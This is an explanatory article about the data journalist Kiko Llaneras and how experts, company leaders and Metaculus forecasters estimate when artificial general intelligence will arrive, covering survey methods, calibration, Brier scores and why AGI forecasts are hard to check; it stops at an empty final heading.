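# Kiko Llaneras on expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence

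## Who is Kiko Llaneras, and how does he think predictions should be made?

Kiko Llaneras is a Spanish engineer and data journalist. He runs the data and graphics team at El País, the Madrid daily, and writes its weekly newsletter explaining the news with data, charts and, quite often, predictions. He has written about when researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. That definition is loose, and everyone who forecasts AGI defines it more precisely in their own way, so two people who give different dates may be predicting different things.

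Kiko Llaneras came to journalism from academic research. Real Instituto Elcano's *Kiko Llaneras*, a short biography from a Madrid think tank, lists a doctorate in industrial automation and electronics engineering from the Polytechnic University of Valencia and a lectureship at the University of Girona, where he researched computational biology. As a researcher, he spent about ten years on mathematical models of bacteria, according to Arias (2024), in *Kiko Llaneras, periodista de datos (El País)*, a long interview in which he also explains how he makes predictions. He co-founded Politikon, a Spanish outlet for political analysis, helped launch the newspaper El Español and wrote for the culture magazine Jot Down. He has written for El País since 2016.

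The newsletter began in about 2020. In March 2024 it had 35,000 subscribers, a tenth of everyone who paid to read El País, and South Summit's *Kiko Llaneras*, a conference biography, now gives a figure above 42,000. In April 2024 it won a Spanish prize for innovation in journalism, against 44 other entries. *‘La newsletter de Kiko Llaneras’ (El País) gana el IV Premio* (Carvajal, 2024) reports that the jury praised it for handling complex subjects in plain, conversational language and called it one of the first newsletters with a personal voice at a Spanish newspaper. So the people he asks to accept percentages are mostly ordinary newspaper readers.

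His book, *Piensa claro: Ocho reglas para descifrar el mundo* (roughly, "Think clearly: eight rules for deciphering the world"), came out in 2022. Penguin (2025) published the English edition, *Think Clearly*, in January 2025. The Spanish blurb, which the bookseller LoveReading carries, says the book teaches people to distrust their intuition, avoid common errors and make reliable predictions. The questions listed in the blurb include how we knew that the covid vaccines would work, what ridiculous prejudice spoiled the signing of the basketball player Marc Gasol, and what the secret is of a "superforecaster", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's word for someone who predicts world events unusually well. Penguin's *Think Clearly* adds the question of how Barack Obama made decisions and still slept peacefully.

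### Base rates, medians and forecasts

Both blurbs also ask why so many footballers are born in January. To tell that the number is surprising, you need a base rate, a term forecasters use constantly. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened before, and it serves as the starting point for a prediction. Roughly one person in twelve has a January birthday, so you would expect about two in a squad of 24 players. Six would probably need an explanation. The usual one is that youth football groups children by calendar year, so those born in January are the oldest and biggest in their group.

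People who rely on intuition tend to skip this step and start with the details of the case. Someone who wonders whether a government will last its full term will usually think about the personalities in the cabinet. A forecaster first counts how many earlier governments lasted, then adjusts the estimate for the personalities. This is difficult with AGI because there are no earlier cases to count. Anyone who wants a base rate has to take one from something similar, such as how often engineers have delivered a promised technology on schedule, and people can disagree about what counts as similar.

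A forecast here means a statement about the future that somebody can later check. For AGI it is often a year. When many experts each give one, the usual summary is the median, the middle answer when they are sorted in order. Suppose five researchers say 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100. The median is 2035 and the average is about 2049. If the last researcher had said 2500 instead, the average would be about 2129, but the median would still be 2035. Because a single far-off date can shift the average so much, people who summarise such answers prefer the median. However, the median doesn't show how much the experts disagree. It would also be 2035 if all five researchers had said 2035.

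### From a seat count to a chance

Llaneras has worked on election predictions since 2012, and he uses elections as an example of how he wants predictions to change. Traditional articles use polls to predict how many seats each party will win. He would rather give the probability that a party reaches a majority. He told Arias that an exact seat count conveys false certainty, and that using a model to turn polls into probabilities is more honest.

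Two articles from the campaign for Spain's general election of 29 November 2026 illustrate the two styles, though neither is by Llaneras. *Qué decía la media de las encuestas antes del apagón* (Sánchez, Díez and Jara, 2026), in elDiario.es, averaged the published polls and put the two big parties of the right, the PP and Vox, above 190 seats combined, with 176 needed for a majority. El Español's *En 6.000 simulaciones ante el 29-N, Sánchez sólo tiene el 0,1%* (2026) instead reported how often different outcomes occurred in 6,000 simulated elections. The right fell short of a majority in 0.1% of them, and the Socialists matched or beat the PP in seats in 8.5%. In 19%, the right and a small party from Navarre together reached the 210 seats needed for constitutional reform.

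This kind of simulation usually starts from an average of the polls. It shifts each party's vote up or down at random, by about as much as past polls have missed, then converts the votes into seats province by province and records who has a majority. It repeats this thousands of times, and the probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it occurs.

The polling average puts the right about fifteen seats above a majority, but how safe that lead is depends on how wrong polls tend to be. If a forecast is centred on 190 seats and its errors follow a bell curve, a typical error (one standard deviation) of 5 seats gives the right about a 99.8% chance of a majority. The chance falls to about 91% if the typical error is 11 seats, and to about 83% if it is 15. A reader who sees only the headline "190 seats" can't tell which of these chances applies.

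People who look at the same election can disagree about how likely a majority is, and seat totals alone would not show that disagreement. laSexta's *La predicción de Pablo Simón para el 29N* (2026) reported an appearance in early October in which the political scientist Pablo Simón gave the right a 90% chance of a majority. El Español's simulations put it at 99.9%. Simón therefore allowed a one-in-ten chance that the right would fall short, compared with one in a thousand in El Español's simulations.

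A probability can also come from a person's judgment rather than a simulation. Llaneras told Arias that he and his colleagues had recently begun to try out subjective predictions, where a person reads up on a question, thinks about it and writes down a figure. Sometimes the figure is surely just a hunch, but the practice fits with an argument he has made elsewhere. In the magazine Letras Libres, Llaneras (2023) complained that "the tribe of numbers" had nearly won a monopoly on good method, when rational scrutiny is really distinguished by logic, which belongs neither to the sciences nor to the humanities. On that view, the 70% in a subjective forecast does not have to be calculated to be useful, because it commits the person who wrote it.

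### Predictions that cannot fail

Llaneras thinks most punditry lacks commitment. In the interview, he said it is easy to make broad, unfalsifiable claims about something like a presidential election, and to alternate between positions so as to be right in the end. For example, a columnist could write in March that the president is in serious trouble and in June that it would be foolish to write the president off, then point to whichever column matches the result in November. Llaneras calls this an evasive strategy. An author who never gives a specific probability has plenty of room to claim accuracy afterwards.

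Claims about AI are prone to this kind of vagueness. "Human-level AI could arrive sooner than we think" is compatible with it arriving next year, in 2090, or never, since "could" leaves open the possibility that it won't arrive at all.

His remedy is to publish predictions for each new year as it begins and review them when it ends. He gives each prediction a probability so that readers can see how confident he is, make their own estimates and compare them with his. In the review, he acknowledges his misses as well as his hits. He calls the review an exercise in humility and transparency, and says that readers appreciate it and find it entertaining.

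Predictions need both numbers and a later review. If nobody revisits the numbers, the author faces no consequences for being wrong. Without numbers, the author can decide in December what the January text meant, as a columnist can. The review also needs to cover every prediction, because someone who makes thirty and looks back only on the twelve that went well shows little about their accuracy. Each prediction needs a date and wording that leaves no room for argument, such as "unemployment will be higher in December than it was in January, 30%" rather than "the economy will struggle."

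### Telling readers what is not known

Llaneras is also open about uncertainty in work other than forecasts. He told Arias that his team follows the scientific method and that the main difference between a researcher and a journalist is time. A journalist working in a hurry has to assume that the answers are incomplete and provisional. His team therefore tells readers what it has and has not looked into, and explains its sources and methods. Given the deadlines, others may not always be able to reproduce the work, but they should at least be able to check it.

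Llaneras sets his tone by writing for the person he was two weeks earlier, before he had read up on the subject and talked to experts. This puts him on equal footing with the reader and makes him sound less authoritative, which he thinks is right because two weeks of research don't make anyone an expert. This approach seems sensible for a journalist covering AGI, since the experts themselves are largely guessing.

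Llaneras thinks that readers tolerate uncertainty well and that journalists should not underestimate them, though editors might object that readers want answers. He speaks from experience, and the growth of his newsletter is consistent with his view. But people who sign up for a data newsletter are probably more patient with margins of error than the average front-page reader, so his claim may well be truer of his audience than of the general public.

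This advice conflicts somewhat with his case for numbers. The ways of conveying uncertainty he mentions include words like *podría* ("could") and *quizás* ("perhaps"), which are the same words that let the evasive columnist avoid accountability. The two pieces of advice are reasonably compatible if journalists use these words in reporting, to describe how solid a finding is, and use numbers for forecasts, which can eventually be checked against an outcome.

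### Does a probability say anything?

Llaneras admits that talking in probabilities can sometimes look like asserting nothing concrete. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance seems safe whether or not it happens, because they called it likely but left a 30% chance that it wouldn't occur. This objection is hard to answer when there is only one forecast.

Ten predictions are much easier to judge than one. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the things to which they give a 70% chance happen. Suppose a journalist publishes ten predictions in January, on unrelated subjects, and gives each a 70% chance. She should then expect about seven to come true. Six or eight would be fine as well, and luck alone will push even a perfectly calibrated forecaster outside that range about three years in ten. But if four or fewer come true, she was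 probably too sure of herself, because that should happen less than one year in twenty if the chances were really 70%. All ten should come true only about 3% of the time, so that result would suggest her probabilities were too low.

The ten subjects have to be unrelated. Ten predictions about one election night will tend to come true or fail together, so they test her about as well as two or three unrelated predictions would. The probabilities can differ, and their sum is the number of hits to expect.

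A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be worth reading. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she is only repeating the base rate, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster says 80% on some mornings and 5% on others, and it rains on about 80% of the first group and 5% of the second.

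How much readers can learn from a track record also depends on how extreme the forecasts are. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to each of ten separate events and another gives 99.9% to the same ten. If all ten happen, readers learn little about which forecaster is better, because that result had a 35% chance even by the more cautious forecaster's numbers. If one event doesn't happen, that is about what the cautious forecaster expected. But the other forecaster's numbers implied only a 1% chance of any miss, so readers would be right to stop trusting them.

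This approach works because elections, league tables and unemployment figures arrive on schedule, so most predictions on a yearly list can be checked by December. A forecast that gives AGI an even chance of arriving by some year in the 2040s may take two decades to provide a single result to check.

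## What does he report about the dates that experts expect, and how far do experts disagree?

Llaneras opened a February 2023 essay in Letras Libres by describing a recent survey of hundreds of experts. Each gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that an AI with human-like intelligence would exist. Half named a year before 2061, and 90% named one within a century. Llaneras concluded that we could live to see such an AI. That seems fair, since a reader who was 40 at the time would be 78 in 2061.

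He gives no date of his own in the essay. He thought expectations were probably inflated, but he was sure the technology would have consequences. He called it reckless to predict the uses of a new technology, and mentioned possible ones, such as writing and painting, only as questions. Most of the essay is about why people should combine the sciences and the humanities, and he cites the survey mainly to show how excited the experts were.

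Llaneras didn't name the study, but it is almost certainly the survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the summer of 2022. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends, plotted 356 answers to that survey in *AI timelines* (2023) and highlighted the same two results, that half of the experts gave a date before 2061 and 90% gave one within 100 years. He probably took his figures from that chart, because AI Impacts' own researchers used a different calculation and got 2060 instead of 2061.

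AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than "human-like intelligence", because a machine that only matched people would not meet it. The later surveys and predictions came out after Llaneras's essay, and the comparisons with them are not his.

### Half of the experts and half of the chance

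It is easy to read "half of the experts said before 2061" as "experts think there is a 50% chance by 2061". Those are different claims. Five invented respondents show why:

| Respondent | Year by which they see a 50% chance | Their chance by 2061 | Their chance by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2035 | 65% | 75% |
| Bruno | 2045 | 60% | 70% |
| Carla | 2061 | 50% | 60% |
| Diego | 2110 | 5% | 25% |
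| Elena | 2130 | 5% | 20% |
| Group | 2061 (median) | 37% (average) | 50% (average) |

The median year is 2061, but the average chance by 2061 is 37%, and it doesn't reach 50% until 2080. This is because Ana and Bruno expect the technology early but aren't very sure of it, while Diego and Elena are nearly certain that it won't exist by 2061. The average can also reach 50% before the median year. If Ana and Bruno gave 95% by 2061 and Diego and Elena gave 30%, the average would be 60%.

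The 90% in the essay is the share of experts who see at least a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within a century, including any who see only an even chance by 2120. It is easy to misread as experts seeing a 90% chance within a century.

Llaneras worded both figures correctly. The distinction made little difference in this case, because the median of the individual years was 2061 and the averaged chances reached 50% in 2060.

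### The same researchers, 2047 and 2116

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

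The 2047 date, often called the median forecast, corresponds to the 2080 in the table above, not the 2061. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

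A separate group of 774 respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for tasks. This gap is very strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

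Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two groups' answers are seven decades apart. One possible cause is that the jobs group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they reached the main question with a hard case in mind. Another difference is that only the tasks group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Neither difference looks big enough to explain the gap.

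Whether Llaneras's conclusion holds depends on which question is used. A reader who was 40 in 2023 would be 64 in 2047 and 133 in 2116. A comment under *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar objection to telling people that experts expect human-level AI in their lifetime.

Another change in wording changed the answers, even though the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities and gave the years ("by when is there a 50% chance?"). The others got fixed years and gave the probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The first group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference can't be due to who answered.

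These results suggest that most respondents have no date in mind and work one out only when asked. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The forecasts have also moved unevenly. The HLMI date shifted by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years over the roughly fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for occupations moved from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116.

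The experts also differ greatly from one another. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, reproduces an older survey of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists. Their median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050. The average was 2072 and the standard deviation was 110 years, both of which a few very late answers can inflate.

Some experts also doubt that current approaches will lead to AGI. In April 2025 Llaneras's newspaper covered a survey of 475 AI academics and professionals by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an American scientific society. According to *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025), the research institute ELLIS Alicante's copy of the article, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. AGI could still arrive early if someone finds a better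 approach, so this result can't be compared directly with the 2047 date.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, using a much more specific definition than most. The system must be on the market and can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

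According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition people can easily omit when they quote it. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, with half of that probability falling by 2050, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. By the same rough arithmetic, it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions, since the question was when a majority of them would agree that AGI had arrived. If they were slow to be convinced, the date would be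 later even if the technology were ready.

This target is easier than HLMI in two respects, because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. Yet in 2026 the panel gave a later date for it than the AI researchers had given for HLMI in 2023. Who is asked, and how, can evidently affect the forecast date more than two and a half years of progress in AI.

The panel's shorter-range forecasts already seemed to underestimate the pace of progress while the survey was open. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May the evaluator METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

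AI made much more progress after the survey closed. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored many forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, including his own as a member of the panel. By September, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Todd had expected 97% in 2030, and he expected faster progress than most of the panel. Also in September, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. When AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, their median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

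The panel would probably give an earlier year for AGI if it answered again now. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so success there is weaker evidence of ability in nursing administration or diplomacy, both of which the institute's definition requires. That is a reasonable argument for moving the date less than the mathematics alone would suggest, but hardly for leaving it at 2050.

### The people who build it

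Company leaders give much earlier dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) had all predicted AGI within five years. They therefore expected it by about the spring of 2030, a date by which the AI Impacts researchers had given it well under an even chance.

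The individual statements are less definite than that suggests. Benzinga, an investor news site, reports that Amodei projected AGI for 2026 or 2027 but called the trends behind his projection empirical regularities, not scientific laws. He said he would bet on the trends continuing but wasn't sure they would. He didn't give odds there, so the bet is hard to score. In the same article, Altman says only that AGI could arrive as early as 2025.

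The leaders' discussions of AGI also tend to set a high bar for what counts as AGI. When Amodei and Hassabis appeared on a World Economic Forum podcast, the host introduced AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything". Hassabis said its arrival would be followed by uncharted waters. People who combine a date from one interview with a definition from another may end up with a prediction that nobody made.

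All of these men run companies that benefit when investors and customers think AGI is near. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) called his picture of the future a set of guesses and warned against "talking your book", which means promoting whatever you have money in. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* concludes that such incentives make chief executives' statements weak evidence.

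However, Todd found that company leaders had forecast rather well over the previous 18 months, though they were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. As a rule of thumb, he says, what a company leader promises in six months tends to take six to 18 months. Todd has a stake too, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and 18 months of test scores and revenue figures don't test forecasts of when AGI will arrive. But his results are a good reason to check people's records before dismissing them for having an interest.

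Investors make these predictions too. The State of AI Report, which Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes every autumn, ended its October 2026 list of forecasts with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this forecast comes without a definition, which will make it hard to grade. Benaich, like Llaneras, grades his old predictions in public. He scored the previous year's as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

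The title *AI 2027* causes a different confusion, between the most likely year and the median. Its writers later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance, gives 2028 and 2029 12% each, and spreads the remaining 61% thinly over later years thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but also that AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

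### Dates that have already passed

In April 2024, the year after he founded the AI company xAI, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In May 2022 his date had been 2029, according to the *Timeline of AI timelines*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, lists the 2025 prediction as a miss.

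By September 2026 the site had settled five predictions. It counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. It counted Musk's and three others as wrong. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

One in five is a poor base rate, because five cases would fit a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to about 70%. The site also picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and it marks a forecast that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true. The record does support some caution when a well-known person names a date a year or two away.

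The failure of past predictions can't show that AGI is far off. Even on the day before AGI arrives, every prediction of an earlier date will have failed. Experts also sometimes predict dates that are too late. According to Our World in Data, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. The researchers who expected a great unsolved problem in mathematics to be solved in 2054 seem to have made the same kind of mistake.

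People sometimes disagree about whether a prediction failed. In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was two to three years away from something that, according to a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, sounded a lot like AGI. That period ended in August 2026. By the Forecasting Research Institute's definition his prediction was too early, because in May 2026 its panel still expected AGI to be decades away. But Chen, Belkin and Bergen (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, and if they are right, he was roughly on time.

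## How does he use Metaculus, and what can such a platform say about AGI?

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can give probabilities for defined questions and get a score once the answers are known. Llaneras joined in April 2021, and by June 2026 his profile showed 176 predictions and 40 comments. He also writes questions for others to forecast. In a post that Metaculus (2025) shared, he said that *Think Clearly* has a chapter on forecasting that includes the story of the site.

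He used Metaculus for elections in 2024, when countries with nearly half the world's people were voting. In *2024 International Elections Hub*, Llaneras (2024) told forecasters that he had begun by asking whether it is possible to predict elections everywhere. He promised to cover their predictions in his newsletter and on social media. The platform probably appeals to a newspaper because no data team could build a polling model for every country that votes in a year.

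### A Wikipedia for forecasts

Llaneras told Arias that these platforms work as a kind of Wikipedia for forecasts. People discuss a hard question, such as whether there would be a peace deal in Ukraine before 2026, and the forecast changes as they add data and analysis. The participants range from hobbyists to experts with inside information, a mix he thinks is hard to find elsewhere. He also likes the scoring, which reflects accuracy and risk, giving people a reason to be careful.

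He doesn't think the users necessarily know more than professional journalists. He said the platforms had been valuable for anticipating events in the war in Ukraine because they combine many people's knowledge and users can update forecasts quickly. He gave no figures to support this and described the platforms as a complement to other analysis.

The comparison with Wikipedia works well for how knowledge builds up, but less well for how people correct mistakes. Someone with a source may correct a wrong date on Wikipedia within the hour, but nobody can look up the answer to a forecasting question until the event happens or the deadline passes.

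### How a question becomes a forecast

Anyone can suggest a question, and moderators check it before it opens, according to Wikiwand. The answer can be yes or no, a number or a date. Each question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it, and these are harder to write than they look. Llaneras asked whether Pedro Sánchez would still be "president of Spain" at the end of 2025. Spain is a monarchy, and Sánchez's title is president of the government, usually translated into English as prime minister. Everyone knew what Llaneras meant, but good criteria leave no room for dispute. When he asked whether 2025 would be the warmest year on record, he named the European weather centre ECMWF as the judge, which matters because agencies' temperature records differ slightly.

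Participants give a probability and can change it until the question closes. If the answer is a date, they spread their probability over the possible years. Metaculus combines the latest forecasts into a community prediction. For yes-or-no questions this is a median, so a single extreme forecast barely moves it, and recent forecasts get more weight.

When the answer is known, Metaculus settles the question and participants gain or lose points. They earn points for being right and for being more accurate than the community, so copying the community's forecast doesn't earn them many points.

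### The 2025 tournament

Metaculus' *Kiko Llaneras Tournament* had 35 questions, nearly all about what would happen in 2025. Llaneras asked about elections in Poland, Ecuador and Romania, house prices in Madrid, Bitcoin, the Eurovision Song Contest, the release of Grand Theft Auto VI and a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The tournament resembles the list of predictions he publishes each January, except that a few hundred participants supply the probabilities. Of the 24 results at the top of his profile, 13 were yes and 11 were no, so nobody could have done well by always giving the same answer.

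Three of those 24 questions were about AI. In March 2025 the crowd gave a 98% chance that OpenAI would announce GPT-5 that year, and OpenAI did so in August. Another question was whether Anthropic would announce Claude 4, which it did. The third was whether an AI would score above 85% on the FrontierMath test before 2026, and none did.

The FrontierMath question is the most useful of the three for anyone interested in AGI because the benchmark measures ability. A company chooses what to call its next model, and OpenAI had already said in February that GPT-5 was months away, so the 98% was mostly a forecast of whether it would keep to its plans. The best FrontierMath score was 40% at the end of 2025, according to Todd, so the answer was clearly no, but nine months later the best score was 94%. Someone who saw only the "no" could not have told how soon that would change.

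### Scoring the crowd

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Because the difference is squared, a confident mistake raises the score far more than a hesitant one.

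The table shows scores for eight of the tournament's questions. The scores are based on the crowd's forecasts in March 2025, when 128 to 278 people had answered each question.

| Question | Crowd's forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez still in office at the end of 2025 | 97% | Yes | 0.001 |
| 2025 the warmest year on record | 75% | No | 0.563 |
| OpenAI announces GPT-5 | 98% | Yes | 0.000 |
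| Liverpool win the Champions League | 14.2% | No | 0.020 |
| Bluesky reaches 100 million users | 16% | No | 0.026 |
| Average wealth per adult rose in 2024 | 95% | Yes | 0.003 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski elected president of Poland | 80% | No | 0.640 |
| World's five largest companies all in tech | 90% | Yes | 0.010 |
| Mean | | | 0.158 |

Metaculus lists six of these outcomes. The other two are easy to confirm. Sánchez stayed in office, and Paris Saint-Germain won the Champions League.

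The crowd did better than 0.25, but so can anyone who knows that most prime ministers survive a given year. Two misses account for 95% of the total. If every probability had been exactly right, the crowd would have averaged one miss and a score of about 0.10, but it would still have had two or more misses about a quarter of the time. This result is therefore no reason to think the crowd was badly calibrated.

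It also gives no reason to think the crowd forecast well. Trzaskowski lost with 49.1% of the vote, and if one Polish voter in a hundred had switched to him, the mean would have been 0.08. The same page listed two questions from another series. The crowd gave a 65% chance to a ceasefire in Ukraine before 2026, and a 30% chance to Elon Musk both leaving his role as Donald Trump's adviser and being publicly criticised by Trump. No lasting ceasefire came, and Trump and Musk fell out in June. If Metaculus resolved the first question as no and the second as yes, including them raises the mean to about 0.22.

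A much larger set of questions gives a better idea of the platform's record. A comment under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an older analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an overall Brier score of 0.126 for the community. The discussion also covers why the site seemed to do worse on AI than on other subjects. These are all the crowd's forecasts, so they don't show how good Llaneras's own are.

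The Brier score also helps explain why a crowd can do well without knowing more than journalists. Suppose two people give an event 60% and 90%. If it happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while the average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.585 and the 75% forecast scores 0.5625. The combined forecast is better than their average score either way. Metaculus uses a median for yes-or-no questions, which doesn't guarantee this, but the reasoning is similar. The benefit depends on people being wrong in different ways, since combining two forecasts of 75% would change nothing.

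### Two questions about AGI

Metaculus has two main questions on when AGI will arrive. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier target. A single system must do all of the following:

- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize (a contest that nobody has held since 2019)
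- score at least 90% on a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam
- learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play, well enough to explore all 24 rooms

The harder question opened in August 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on another forecasting site, repeats its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange images and audio and judges are told to ask difficult questions. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on a question set covering dozens of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

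Both forecasts have moved a lot since 2020. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the median for the harder question was about 50 years away that year. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median for the easier one went from 2050 to 2042 and then to January 2026, which has now passed. The table shows how the forecasts changed after that. The dates in brackets contain the middle half of the probability, so the crowd saw a 25% chance of a date before that range and a 25% chance of one after it.

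| Forecast made | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | January 2032 (July 2027 to April 2043) |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | |
| July 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

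Metaculus still listed the July figures in October 2026, so they probably don't reflect the autumn's progress in mathematics.

The easier target was forecast to be two years away in December 2024, in October 2025 and when Metaculus listed it in June 2026. By July it had come nearly ten months closer. For the harder question, the median date moved earlier by 21 months in the winter of 2024–25, later by 38 months by October 2025, and then earlier by 31 months. Llaneras counts quick updating as a strength, and it probably is when forecasting a war. Some of the movement in the AGI forecasts looks like a reaction to whatever AI news was recent, although there was real news in both directions and even the largest move is small compared with the forecasts' ranges.

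The forecasts also don't fit together very well. On a related question, the crowd expects superintelligent AI 28 months after the easier target. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for the harder target, which a superintelligent system ought to meet easily. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because medians don't add up the way averages do, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the harder target. But it is a good reason not to build a timeline by adding Metaculus forecasts together. Some of the forecasts also come from very small groups. For example, only 35 people contributed to the forecast that the world economy will be growing 7.41% a year five years after AGI.

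### Why a good record may not carry over

Someone forecasting a Polish election can use polls and earlier elections. AGI has no earlier cases to provide a base rate, so forecasters mostly extend trends. Expecting next year to look like this one often works in politics, but that habit has led to poor forecasts in AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd made a related mistake with test scores by not fully appreciating that, when progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%.

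Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove an error that most of the forecasters share. Metaculus is open to anyone, but the people who choose to forecast AGI probably read many of the same reports and follow the same researchers, so their forecasts are likely to be too early or too late together. The variety that Llaneras values is probably greater on questions about Ukraine or football.

The scoring is also weaker. The easier AGI question closes on 1 January 2200, so a participant who thinks the answer is 2070 has few points to gain or lose during their lifetime. It takes well over a hundred settled questions to reliably tell a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true 60% of the time, and each AGI question will produce only one result.

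The criteria may also miss what people mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours argues that the harder question is too strict because it requires robotics, and too lenient because it doesn't test whether a system can carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. An AI that did every office job in Spain wouldn't count if it couldn't put together the model car, while one that passed all four tests might still be unable to run a small business for a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a median of 2047 in spring 2026, and the Metaculus crowd gave 2030 that summer. Different definitions surely explain part of that gap but probably not all of it, and neither group has a record of AGI forecasts that would show which to trust.

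AI systems may soon forecast better than people. Professionals only narrowly beat the best bots in Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* for 2026, and AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places that September in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that there is less evidence of how well they predict long-term, society-wide or very strange events, and AGI is all of these.

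### A range that people can check

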